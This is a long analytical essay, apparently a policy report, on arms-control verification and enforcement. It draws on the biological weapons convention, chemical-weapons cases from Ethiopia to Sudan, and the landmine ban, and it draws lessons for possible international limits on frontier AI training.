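Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, W is what the new weapons would be worth once the deal had broken down, and k is the cost of the program. A state that cheats loses S even if its program succeeds, because the finished weapons become known.

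If S is 20, W is 100, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, the state complies as long as τ is at least 0.39, which might be achievable with spies and satellites. If λ is 0.2 instead, τ has to be at least 0.94. Monitoring therefore has to be closer when it is easier to arm quickly.

In the model, a deal is always possible if access is unlimited, however strong the temptation to cheat, because detection can be made as likely as necessary. But inspectors also see other things, and if the access needed to reassure one side would also help it attack or outbuild the other, no deal is possible. Britain refused inspections of its forces between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks had run down, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to protect it.

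Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

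Verification can be designed to reveal fewer secrets. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

If this theory is right, a biological weapons ban without inspections should fail, because outsiders can see so little. Coe and Vaynman count an agreement as a deal only if no party arms under it. By that standard, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was never a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union, although both signed it.

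### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that technology could make verifying AI agreements more intrusive rather than less. He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance and to share some records of how their chips are used. Those records would also contain hints about how fast each country could mobilize its computing power and how its best laboratories work. Better AI systems could infer more from the records, especially by combining them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use.

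A government that fears this will share less. Its rival will then be less certain of its compliance and ask for more access. Opponents of the agreement at home will present every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. Daley points to the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they agreed on left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

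Daley's feedback loop is plausible, but no agreement of this kind exists to test it on, and better monitoring helped in at least one important case. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the SALT agreement of 1972 possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. That case may differ from Daley's because satellites would have photographed Soviet missiles with or without a treaty, so signing one revealed little more. Daley's argument is about information that a government hands over because it has signed. If that is the difference, better national monitoring should make agreement easier, while better analysis of shared records could make it easier or harder.

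### Did the convention help the cheat?

One reply to the pessimists is that the honest side lost very little by joining the convention. Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before the signing, in part because his government saw little military use for them, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union had already decided to expand its program. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a large program and the United States none. The convention also left the United States free to work on defenses. R Street's statement that the honest parties never saw the cheating coming is only partly right, because the United States suspected it from 1980 but underestimated its scale until the defections.

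This reply works for the convention but gives little reassurance about AI. The United States gave up little under the treaty because it no longer wanted what the treaty banned, whereas both the United States and China are still interested in frontier AI. A state that kept a strict training-compute limit while its rival cheated would give up something valuable, as in the figures at the start, where it loses 15. The convention isn't an example of such a loss, but it does show that a government can hide a very large breach for well over a decade.

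Another reply is that a treaty makes exposure more damaging when it comes. There is some support for this. Without the convention, a Soviet stockpile would have been lawful, since the older Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only use, and London and Washington would have had weaker grounds for demanding visits. Soviet leaders clearly dreaded exposure. Zilinskas writes that they classified the program more highly than their nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. (They had been secretive earlier too. When a Soviet marshal boasted in 1938 of being ready to use bacteriological weapons, other leaders considered it a gross indiscretion.)

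But fear of exposure led Soviet leaders to hide the program better, whereas the penalty-coordination view needs that fear to make leaders comply. When two governments did find out, they imposed no sanctions and told few others, so third countries had no chance to join a penalty. Moscow only had to sit through uncomfortable talks and accept visits it did not want. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union when it decided to expand the program, died nine years before Yeltsin admitted to it.

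## Do states punish known violations? The record on chemical weapons

The Soviet germ program stayed secret for so long partly because it rarely hurt anyone outside its own laboratories. Poison gas is much harder to hide once an army uses it, because survivors need treatment for their blisters. Chemical weapons are therefore a better test of the penalty-coordination view's prediction that states will act together against a violation they know about.

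Two agreements cover chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war and had no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects member states. The Convention's record can show whether governments punish a breach when they have good evidence of one. If they often don't, they are unlikely to punish breaches more reliably under an agreement without inspectors. Because the Convention is verified, its record can't show that states can do without verification.

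### A ban on use and a ban on possession

Twenty-six states signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, according to *Force versus law* (1998), a history of the Red Cross in the Ethiopian war. The preamble, reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, declares that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had already condemned gas. But governments could still develop and stockpile it. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* adds that compliance was voluntary and that the ban implicitly left out civil wars.

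Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, which turned the Protocol into a promise of no first use. The threat of being gassed in return provided a kind of enforcement that needed no coalition, but it didn't protect countries that had no gas.

The Convention gave up that form of enforcement. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) notes that the Convention's members each promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, whatever anyone else does. If a member doesn't correct a violation, the others can instead suspend its rights, recommend collective measures against it, or take the matter to the UN Security Council. Each of these steps requires a vote.

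### Mustard gas in Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Grip and Hart (2009) write in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* that both countries had joined the Protocol, Ethiopia only thirteen days earlier, and that neither appears to have made a reservation. In December Italian aircraft began dropping tear gas and asphyxiating gas. They soon added mustard gas, which blisters skin and lungs and was especially effective against soldiers in light clothing and sandals. An American intelligence bulletin later reported that Italy had dropped 4,336 mustard bombs, and a Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever have reliable figures.

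Other governments knew about it within weeks. Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, reported it to the League of Nations by telegraph on 30 December, and foreign medical staff described the smell of the gas and the wounds. The captain of one British Red Cross unit told reporters at the time that it had treated 3,000 gas cases in March 1936 and that about 60 of those patients had died, according to Time's *Foreign News*. Italian forces sometimes made captured medical workers sign statements that the accusations were false. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose delegates were sending reports from the field, said nothing in public. Its president told colleagues that July that the committee had kept silent because it did not know the truth.

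The League did impose economic sanctions on Italy, but for the invasion rather than for using gas. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* dates them from 11 October 1935 to 15 July 1936, so they began about two months before the first reliable reports of gas. They did not cover oil, and Italian troopships could still use the Suez Canal. The League added no sanctions when it learned of the gas, and it lifted the existing ones about two months after Italy took the Ethiopian capital. Grip and Hart attribute this to the League's need for consensus and to British and French hopes that Italy would side with them against Germany.

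Italy argued, without rejecting the rule, that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for war crimes, and it accused Ethiopian troops of using expanding bullets. *Force versus law* calls this excuse "a pure lie", because Benito Mussolini had been approving gas on other grounds since October and did not mention the enemy's methods until 28 December.

One of Mussolini's telegrams is rare evidence that a violator thought using gas might hurt him at the League. On 28 December he authorized his new commander to use any kind of gas "even on a vast scale", according to *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. On 5 January he told the commander to suspend it "until the Geneva meetings", except in an emergency. But if fear of a penalty restrained him at all, it did so for less than a week. By 9 January he was again justifying gas "in case of necessity", and the Ethiopian government listed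 an attack on the town of Sokota on the 10th.

### Iraq and the Security Council

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and was on the defensive by 1982. It then began using mustard gas systematically against Iran's massed infantry, and later used nerve agents. Iran had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931, according to *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* (Robinson and Goldblat, 1984).

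In March 1984, at Iran's request, the UN secretary-general sent specialists, who confirmed that chemical weapons had been used on Iranian soldiers but did not name Iraq. Iran then asked the Security Council for a resolution condemning Iraq. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that Iraq discussed the matter with the United States and preferred a lower-level response that named no country. The Council issued a statement instead of a resolution, and the statement named no country.

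The Council's language became more direct only slowly. A third UN mission examined weapon parts and casualties in Iran in early 1986 and concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons, according to an account on vLex, a legal database. The Council repeated this finding in a statement that March. But it never named Iraq as the user in a resolution during the war (Asadzade, 2024, *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*), though resolutions carry more legal weight than statements.

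Meanwhile the attacks got worse. An air raid on the Iranian town of Sardasht in June 1987 killed 130 people and injured 8,000. In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed about 5,000 people in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq. Two months later, in *Resolution 612 (1988)*, the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons "contrary to the obligations under the Geneva Protocol". It said it expected "both sides" to refrain, and asked states to control exports of the relevant chemicals to both countries.

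Export controls were the only penalty of any substance, and they were barely a penalty. The United States began requiring licenses for some chemical exports to Iran and Iraq on 30 March 1984. In 1985 a group of mostly Western governments, now called the Australia Group, began to coordinate their export rules. These controls probably made Iraq's chemical weapons program more expensive. But they also applied to Iran, the victim of Iraq's attacks, and they denied Iraq only the ingredients for more gas.

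Iraq's position otherwise improved. The United States restored diplomatic relations in November 1984, eight months after the first UN mission. It also pressed its Export-Import Bank to finance Iraq, guaranteed loans for Iraqi purchases of American crops and supplied secret intelligence, according to the National Security Archive. Asadzade writes that this intelligence helped Iraq plan severe chemical attacks in 1988. Washington wanted to stop revolutionary Iran from winning, and gas was helping Iraq avoid defeat. When Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire that summer, he cited Iraq's chemical weapons as one reason.

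The Council finally threatened penalties on 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire took effect. In Resolution 620, which ICRC's *The Use of Chemical Weapons* reprints, it promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately if anyone used chemical weapons in future. That same week, Iraq was gassing Kurdish villages in its own north. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, publicly accused Iraq in September. Iraq refused to admit UN investigators, as did Turkey, where many survivors had fled. The US Senate passed a sanctions bill that never became law, and the Council took no measures. The Protocol didn't cover civil wars, which gave governments an excuse not to act, but the Council's promise had covered violations "wherever and by whomever committed".

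Iraq did lose its chemical weapons in the 1990s, under UN inspection and severe sanctions, but the Security Council had imposed the sanctions because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. As with Italy, the invasion, rather than the use of gas, led other states to organize heavy penalties.

### Syria before and after it joined

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in the Damascus suburbs, according to the US government. UN investigators confirmed that sarin was used but had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The evidence pointed to the Syrian army. Syria had arguably broken no treaty, since it had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol, which it had joined, may not have covered civil wars.

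President Barack Obama threatened air strikes anyway. He argued that the world had set the limit when governments representing nearly all of its people passed a treaty against chemical weapons. The British parliament voted against joining the strikes, and the US Congress looked likely to do the same. Then Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Under Russian and American pressure, and to avert the strikes, Syria agreed to join the Convention, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Within about a year it had handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of strikes achieved more than any other threat in these six cases, and it came mainly from one government.

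Syria had not declared everything, and from 2014 its forces also dropped chlorine. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that is lawful to own but not to use as a weapon. The Security Council had resolved in 2013 to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. In 2015, with Russia voting in favor, it created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible for the attacks. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for others.

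The Council had a clear rule, a promise to enforce it and a finding from investigators that its own members had appointed. But in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. That autumn Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigators' mandate, and the team closed.

The penalties therefore came from outside the Council. In 2017, the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. President Trump accused Syria of violating the Convention when he announced the strike, though the Convention did not authorize it. After a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites.

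The Convention's members also found a way around the veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, and its new team issued its first findings against the Syrian air force in 2020. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, the first time they had done this to any member. In 2023 they recommended that all members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment.

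Confirmed attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes. The strikes may have been the reason, but the government had also retaken most of the suburbs and towns where it had used gas, so it had less need for chemical weapons. It never fully declared its chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad's government fell to rebels in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with these penalties.

Syria's new government invited the inspectors back. The Syrian state news agency reports that the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, and that Qatar's proposal to do so had 66 sponsors, the most in the organization's history (Eyon 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). It also reports that the head of the OPCW commended Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical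 weapons from ousted regime*). The suspension was a small penalty, but Syria's new rulers wanted it lifted.

### The expulsions after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet chemists, poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

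The British government blamed Russia within eight days and expelled 23 diplomats. Britain, France, Germany and the United States issued a joint statement calling the use of such an agent by a member state a clear violation of the Convention. By the end of the month, more than two dozen countries had expelled some 150 Russians, including 60 expelled by the United States. The OPCW later confirmed which poison the attackers had used but did not identify them.

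Of all the cases, this one comes closest to what the penalty-coordination view describes. Most of the governments that expelled Russian diplomats had suffered no harm from the attack, knew that Russia would expel as many of theirs in return, and acted almost at once. But nearly all of them were in NATO or the European Union or were close partners. No government in Africa or Latin America joined, and some European Union members, including Austria and Greece, stayed out.

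In 2006 Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian agent living in Britain, was murdered in London with polonium in his tea. Polonium kills by radiation, so the Convention does not cover it. Britain expelled four diplomats the following summer, after Russia refused to extradite the main suspect, and no ally did the same. The treaty may account for some of the difference between four expulsions and 150, but these two cases can't show how much, because other things had also changed. In 2006 Western governments still hoped to work with Russia. By 2018 Russia had annexed Crimea and interfered in an American election, and Britain asked its allies for much more help than it had after Litvinenko's death.

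The attack led the European Union to create a standing set of sanctions in October 2018 for the use and spread of chemical weapons. The sanctions freeze assets and ban travel, and can apply to people of any nationality. EU ministers extended the framework on 12 October 2026, to October 2031, and it now covers 31 people and six organizations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* (2026). Nine other European countries, including Norway, Ukraine and Albania, have aligned with the decision, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations pledge alignment with EU's extended chemical weapons sanctions* (2026). The framework means governments don't have to design a new penalty for each attack, though all 27 EU members still have to agree on each person or organization they sanction.

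Russia denied the accusations and does not seem to have changed its conduct. In 2019 it joined a consensus to add Novichok agents to the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but in August 2020 someone in Siberia poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent of the same type. Two months later, the European Union used its new sanctions against six Russian officials and a research institute. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorized the attack on Skripal, and Britain then sanctioned Russia's entire military intelligence agency.

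### Tear gas in the trenches

Most of the chemical weapons that Russia has used in Ukraine are weaker than those used in Syria or Salisbury. Its troops drop tear gas into trenches, often from drones, to force soldiers into the open, where other weapons kill them. The Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids it "as a method of warfare". The United States found in May 2024 that Russia had broken this rule and also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War.

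The OPCW has found tear gas in several sets of samples from the Ukrainian front but has not said who used it. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, Ukraine's 79-page report on one such attack holds Russian soldiers responsible, and the OPCW considers that Ukraine's handling of the evidence meets its standards. In November 2026, 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy said it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia has in turn accused Ukrainian forces of, among other things, using chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, a story from Russian state television. Governments that don't want to take sides can cite these competing accusations as a reason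 to wait.

The United States, Britain and the European Union have each sanctioned Russia's chemical defense troops or institutes connected with them. All three cited chemical weapons, but they had already imposed thousands of sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine. A few more, on military units that rarely use Western banks, probably mattered little to the Kremlin. As with Italy's war in Ethiopia, the sanctions were mainly a response to the invasion, but this time governments added some for the use of chemical weapons.

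Russia has also faced consequences inside the OPCW. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, getting 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). OPCW members vote on these seats by secret ballot, so a government that fears Russia can vote against it without Russia knowing. The secrecy probably contributed to Russia's defeat, but it also makes it hard to tell whether governments were punishing Russia for the tear gas, the Salisbury attack or the invasion itself.

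There is no sign that Russian troops have stopped. The gas helps them take trenches, and the extra penalties for it are small.

### One accuser in Sudan

In May 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war against the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. It imposed sanctions that June and a second round in July 2026. Washington has not disclosed where or exactly when the attacks took place, though press reports suggest the army used chlorine, according to a Nigerian newspaper's story in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The second round bans some flights and restricts American financing and exports, according to a Radio France Internationale report also carried by allAfrica.

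Both rounds came under a law that the US Congress passed in 1991, after Iraq's attacks. It requires sanctions once the president determines that a government has used chemical weapons in violation of international law. It also requires a second round unless, within three months, that government stops, promises not to do it again and allows inspections. The president can waive some of the sanctions or avoid making the determination at all, so the penalties still depend on a political choice. But the law shows how a treaty can make penalties easier to organize, because the treaty helps define the violation that triggers them. The United States used the same law against Russia after Salisbury.

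Sudan called the sanctions "unilateral and unlawful" and accused Washington of ignoring the Convention's own procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Rejects US Sanctions, Denies Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). A few days later it said it was ready to work with the OPCW to check the allegations, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports. Sudan's complaint is self-serving, but other governments do have little basis for judging the accusation, because it comes from one country, which has not published its evidence.

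The OPCW's Executive Council is examining the allegations. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that Sudan will lose its own seat on the council in May 2027 and presents this as a setback. It may only be rotation. Five African states won seats in November. Three were already members, and the other two won the seats held by Sudan and Rwanda, although nobody has accused Rwanda of using chemical weapons.

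### The cases side by side

| Case | Was use known? | Who attributed it? | Who punished it? | Did they cite the treaty? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes, within weeks | Ethiopia and foreign medical staff | Nobody; League sanctions were for the invasion | The League discussed the Protocol | No, apart from a possible pause of a few days |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Yes, officially from 1984 | UN investigators, who named Iraq in 1986 | Nobody, apart from export controls on both sides | Yes | No, the attacks got worse |
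| Syria, from 2013 | Yes | A UN–OPCW team from 2016, the OPCW from 2020 | The US, Britain and France by force; 87 states by vote; others through sanctions | Yes, even before Syria joined | Partly: it gave up most of its stock, then used chlorine and sarin |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Yes, within days | Britain; the OPCW identified only the poison | More than two dozen countries, nearly all allies or partners | Yes | Apparently not |
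| Russia in Ukraine, from 2022 | Yes, though Russia denies it | Ukraine, the US and others; the OPCW has not named a user | The US, Britain and the EU | Yes | No |
| Sudan, 2024 | Disputed | The US, which has not published its evidence | The US | Yes | Unclear |

### Friends, enemies and horror

Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran is the strongest evidence against the penalty-coordination view. The rule was clear, investigators confirmed the breach during the war, and the Security Council cited the Geneva Protocol. By 1986 the chances of discovery and attribution were both close to 1, but hardly any states were willing to join a penalty. An agreement can do little to organize penalties when the states with the most trade and weapons to withhold want the violator to win.

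Relations with the violator explain most of the other cases too. Britain and France were lenient with Italy because they wanted it as an ally, and Russia protected Syria. The governments that punished Syria and Russia hardest were mostly already their opponents. In none of the six cases did a major power impose a heavy penalty on a close ally for using gas. The nearest example is from 2013, when Russia pressed Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but it did so to prevent American airstrikes on Syria.

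Fewer states also took part when the penalty placed a greater burden on them. Eighty-seven voted to suspend Syria's rights, which required almost nothing of them. More than two dozen expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and Russia expelled some of theirs in return. Three bombed Syria. The cases differ in other ways, but free riding would produce this pattern, which suggests that a treaty can produce a large majority for a penalty too mild to deter anyone.

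Horror at the weapon is harder to separate from the treaty, because the horror came first. The 1925 Geneva Protocol cited it in its preamble. In Syria, ordinary bombs and shells killed far more civilians than gas did, but no Western government bombed the Syrian army over those deaths. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when Obama threatened the Syrian government, so he was not punishing a broken promise to the Convention's members. The Convention gave him an argument and later offered a way out of the crisis, since Syria could sign an existing text and admit experienced inspectors. Without it, negotiators would have had to draft terms and assemble an inspection team in a few weeks.

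Tear gas in Ukraine is a better test of what the treaty's text does alone. Few people find tear gas horrifying, and police forces use it on their own citizens. Governments treat its use in war as a violation because the Convention allows it for policing but bans it as a method of warfare. That rule was enough for 35 countries to welcome a report and for several to impose sanctions, but the sanctions were minor and came from Russia's opponents. A limit on frontier AI would be in a similar or worse position, because a forbidden training run would produce no visible injuries or photographs, and most people would need to be told why it mattered.

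The treaties did help states punish violations, beyond what enmity alone explains. The American law of 1991 and the EU's framework could refer to a treaty violation, and the Convention created memberships and offices that other states could take away. Attribution by an international body also seems to have mattered. Members suspended Syria only after the OPCW's own investigators had blamed the Syrian air force, and no comparable majority has acted on the allegations against Sudan, which only the United States has made. That attribution came from the Convention's verification system, so an unverified agreement would start without this advantage.

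An AI agreement without verification might be able to add some means of investigating violations later. The Geneva Protocol had no investigators for its first half-century. The UN sent its first teams to Iran at Iran's request, and in Resolution 620 the Security Council encouraged the secretary-general to investigate further allegations raised by member states. The secretary-general used that arrangement to send investigators to Damascus in 2013, when Syria was still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such a team can work only where someone lets it in, as the Kurds found in 1988. Iran could invite investigators because the victims, craters and unexploded bombs were on its own territory, but the evidence of a secret AI project would mostly be inside the country accused of running it.

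## Do states comply where no penalty is organized? The landmine ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies what its members may do to a violator. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Treaty, lists no penalties for states, and its members have not organized any. Most members have complied anyway, which is hard to explain with the penalty-coordination view.

### What members promise, and who checks

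An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. Members of the convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use such mines, make them, acquire them, keep them or pass them on. Mines that only a vehicle or a soldier with a switch can set off remain lawful. A new member has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear the mines in its soil, and it can ask the other members to extend only the clearance deadline. It may keep a small number of mines for training deminers. Members must also pass laws punishing their own citizens for violations, but more than 50 have not properly done so.

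Every member government reports on its own compliance by 30 April each year. If another member doubts the report, Article 8 lets it ask for an explanation through the UN secretary-general. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the doubting member can take the matter to a meeting of the members, who can vote to send up to nine experts. The accused state has to admit them for up to two weeks. Apparently no member formally started this procedure until July 2025, 26 years after the convention took effect.

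Chemical weapons inspectors routinely visit declared sites, even when nobody suspects a breach. Nobody makes such visits to mine depots, so the reliability of the yearly reports depends on the governments that write them. Finland reported 15,509 training mines for 2024, the most of any member, after using 82 that year. At that rate, the remaining mines would have lasted 189 years. Ukraine declared in its April 2025 report that it produced no antipersonnel mines, but Ukrainian volunteers had spent the winter openly raising money online to make 10,000 of them for drones to drop.

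Both examples come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the campaign that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the ban. The campaign set up the Monitor in 1998, and it is the nearest thing the convention has to an inspectorate, though by its own account it is not "a formal inspection regime". Its researchers work mainly from government documents, news reports, photographs and soldiers' online posts. This method works better for mines than it would for most weapons, because mines injure people who can be interviewed, and deminers can often read the factory markings on the mines they dig up.

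The convention technically has verification, since its members agreed to yearly reports and possible expert missions. But they have relied on the missions so little that the convention is still a useful guide to how states behave without inspectors.

### Late, but mostly obedient

At the end of 2026 the convention had 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Five states had recently left. The United States, China and Russia have never joined. Ninety-four countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, including Croatia, which finished in March 2026.

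Clearance has been slow. In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five did, and most of the countries still clearing mines have been doing so for 20 years or longer. Fourteen asked for extensions in 2025. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometers that year and destroyed 115,000 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Governments blame lack of money, difficult terrain and fighting nearby, and other countries have responded by giving $761 million for mine clearance and related work in 2024. This is largely what Chayes and Chayes would predict.

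Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiled mines, and these deadlines cannot be extended. Greece was due to finish by March 2008. It has destroyed most of its original 1.6 million mines but still reported 261,347 for 2024, and in early 2025 it paused shipments to the Croatian company destroying them. Ukraine was due to finish by June 2010. It has destroyed more than half of the mines it inherited from the Soviet Union but still reports about 3.4 million. The other members urged both countries to present a plan with dates. Greece seems to have been slow rather than dishonest. Ukraine may have been too, but its delay left it with a reserve of banned mines when Russia invaded in 2022.

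### When members were accused of laying mines

Yemen admitted in 2013 that government forces had laid mines near the capital in 2011. The other treaty members asked it to investigate and report back. They have since faced two harder cases.

On 16 July 2025 a mine wounded three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border, and a week later another blew off a soldier's leg. Four days of fighting followed. Thailand said Cambodia had recently laid the mines, which were a type Thailand did not stock. Cambodia, which had hosted the convention's review conference eight months before, said the mines were old. A British expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from pictures that they had been in the ground a few months at most. Thailand asked for an explanation under Article 8 on 24 July, and Cambodia sent its answer in October.

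Thailand also put pressure on Cambodia directly. It kept the border closed, citing Cambodia's poor cooperation on mine clearance as one reason. In November, after another explosion, it suspended a peace declaration that the two countries had signed the month before, and heavy fighting resumed in December. These measures hurt Cambodia, but they were part of a longer territorial dispute, and they were retaliation by the injured state rather than by a coalition formed around the treaty.

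The case against Ukraine began in January 2023, when Human Rights Watch reported that rockets had scattered small plastic mines over the city of Izium while Russian forces held it, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. ICBL-CMC considers the evidence credible. Ukraine promised to examine the reports and said in June 2024 that its security service had opened an investigation, but it gave no results at later meetings. Videos and posts from soldiers on both sides also suggested that Ukrainian drones were dropping mines, although ICBL-CMC could not establish the scale.

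Ukraine's mines breached the convention, while Russia's did not because Russia never joined it, though an older, weaker protocol does bind Russia. Yet the convention's compliance committee said in 2024 that it "appreciates Ukraine's engagement", and at least 46 other countries have condemned Russia's mines in Ukraine or expressed concern about them. Russia has laid far more mines than Ukraine, and as the invader it would have attracted criticism anyway. But if a clear text brought states together against an offender, the responses should have been closer to the reverse. As with poison gas, governments seem to have cared more about who was on their side than about what the treaty said.

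### States that never joined

The convention may also have influenced countries that have never joined it. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four non-members: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The Monitor conclusively documented no transfers of these mines between governments from 1999, when it began publishing, until late 2024.

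ICBL-CMC attributes the halt in exports to the ban movement and "the stigma created by the Mine Ban Treaty". It is crediting its own campaign, and the dates only partly support its account. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The campaign began the same month, so its pressure and the treaty's effect are hard to tell apart.

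In 1999 the Monitor estimated that non-members held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks the total may be below 50 million. Most of this apparent fall could be the correction of a bad guess about China's stockpile. An earlier estimate gave China alone 110 million mines, but in 2014 China said that it had fewer than five million.

Votes at the UN are even weaker evidence. In 2024, 173 countries voted for the yearly resolution supporting the convention, up from 142 in 1997, and only Russia voted against. Myanmar has voted in favor every year since 2022. Yet its army and the militias fighting it both lay mines widely, and in 2025 the country recorded 1,891 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance, more than any other, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

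American landmine policy has changed with the party in the White House. In 2014 President Obama restricted antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in June 2022. Biden's policy also ruled out helping anyone outside the peninsula do what the convention forbids. In November 2024, with Russian infantry advancing, Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the convention, and he sent more in December. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern. A year after these transfers, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the 2022 policy.

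Still, American forces have hardly used these mines since the Gulf War of 1991. The norm may have contributed to that, and so may their having little need for the mines in later wars. Biden's decision suggests that the lack of need mattered more, since he shared the norm but set it aside once an ally was losing ground.

### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's government announced on 1 April that it would leave too. A member can withdraw by giving six months' notice and explaining its reasons.

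| State | Gave notice | Left | Announced intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire mines |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire and produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce mines |

The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen no need to leave the landmine ban. In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons worked better, that mines were ineffective against mechanized infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up too many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without leaving the ban. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that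 they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

Campaigners cite these assessments as evidence that the reasons for the decisions were not really military. They may be partly right, but the situation had also changed. By March 2025 Trump was back in office and had briefly cut off military aid to Ukraine, and governments that doubted American protection may have wanted every weapon available.

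All five had been model members. They had voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines. As late as October 2024, Finland signed a Nordic statement urging every country to join the ban without delay.

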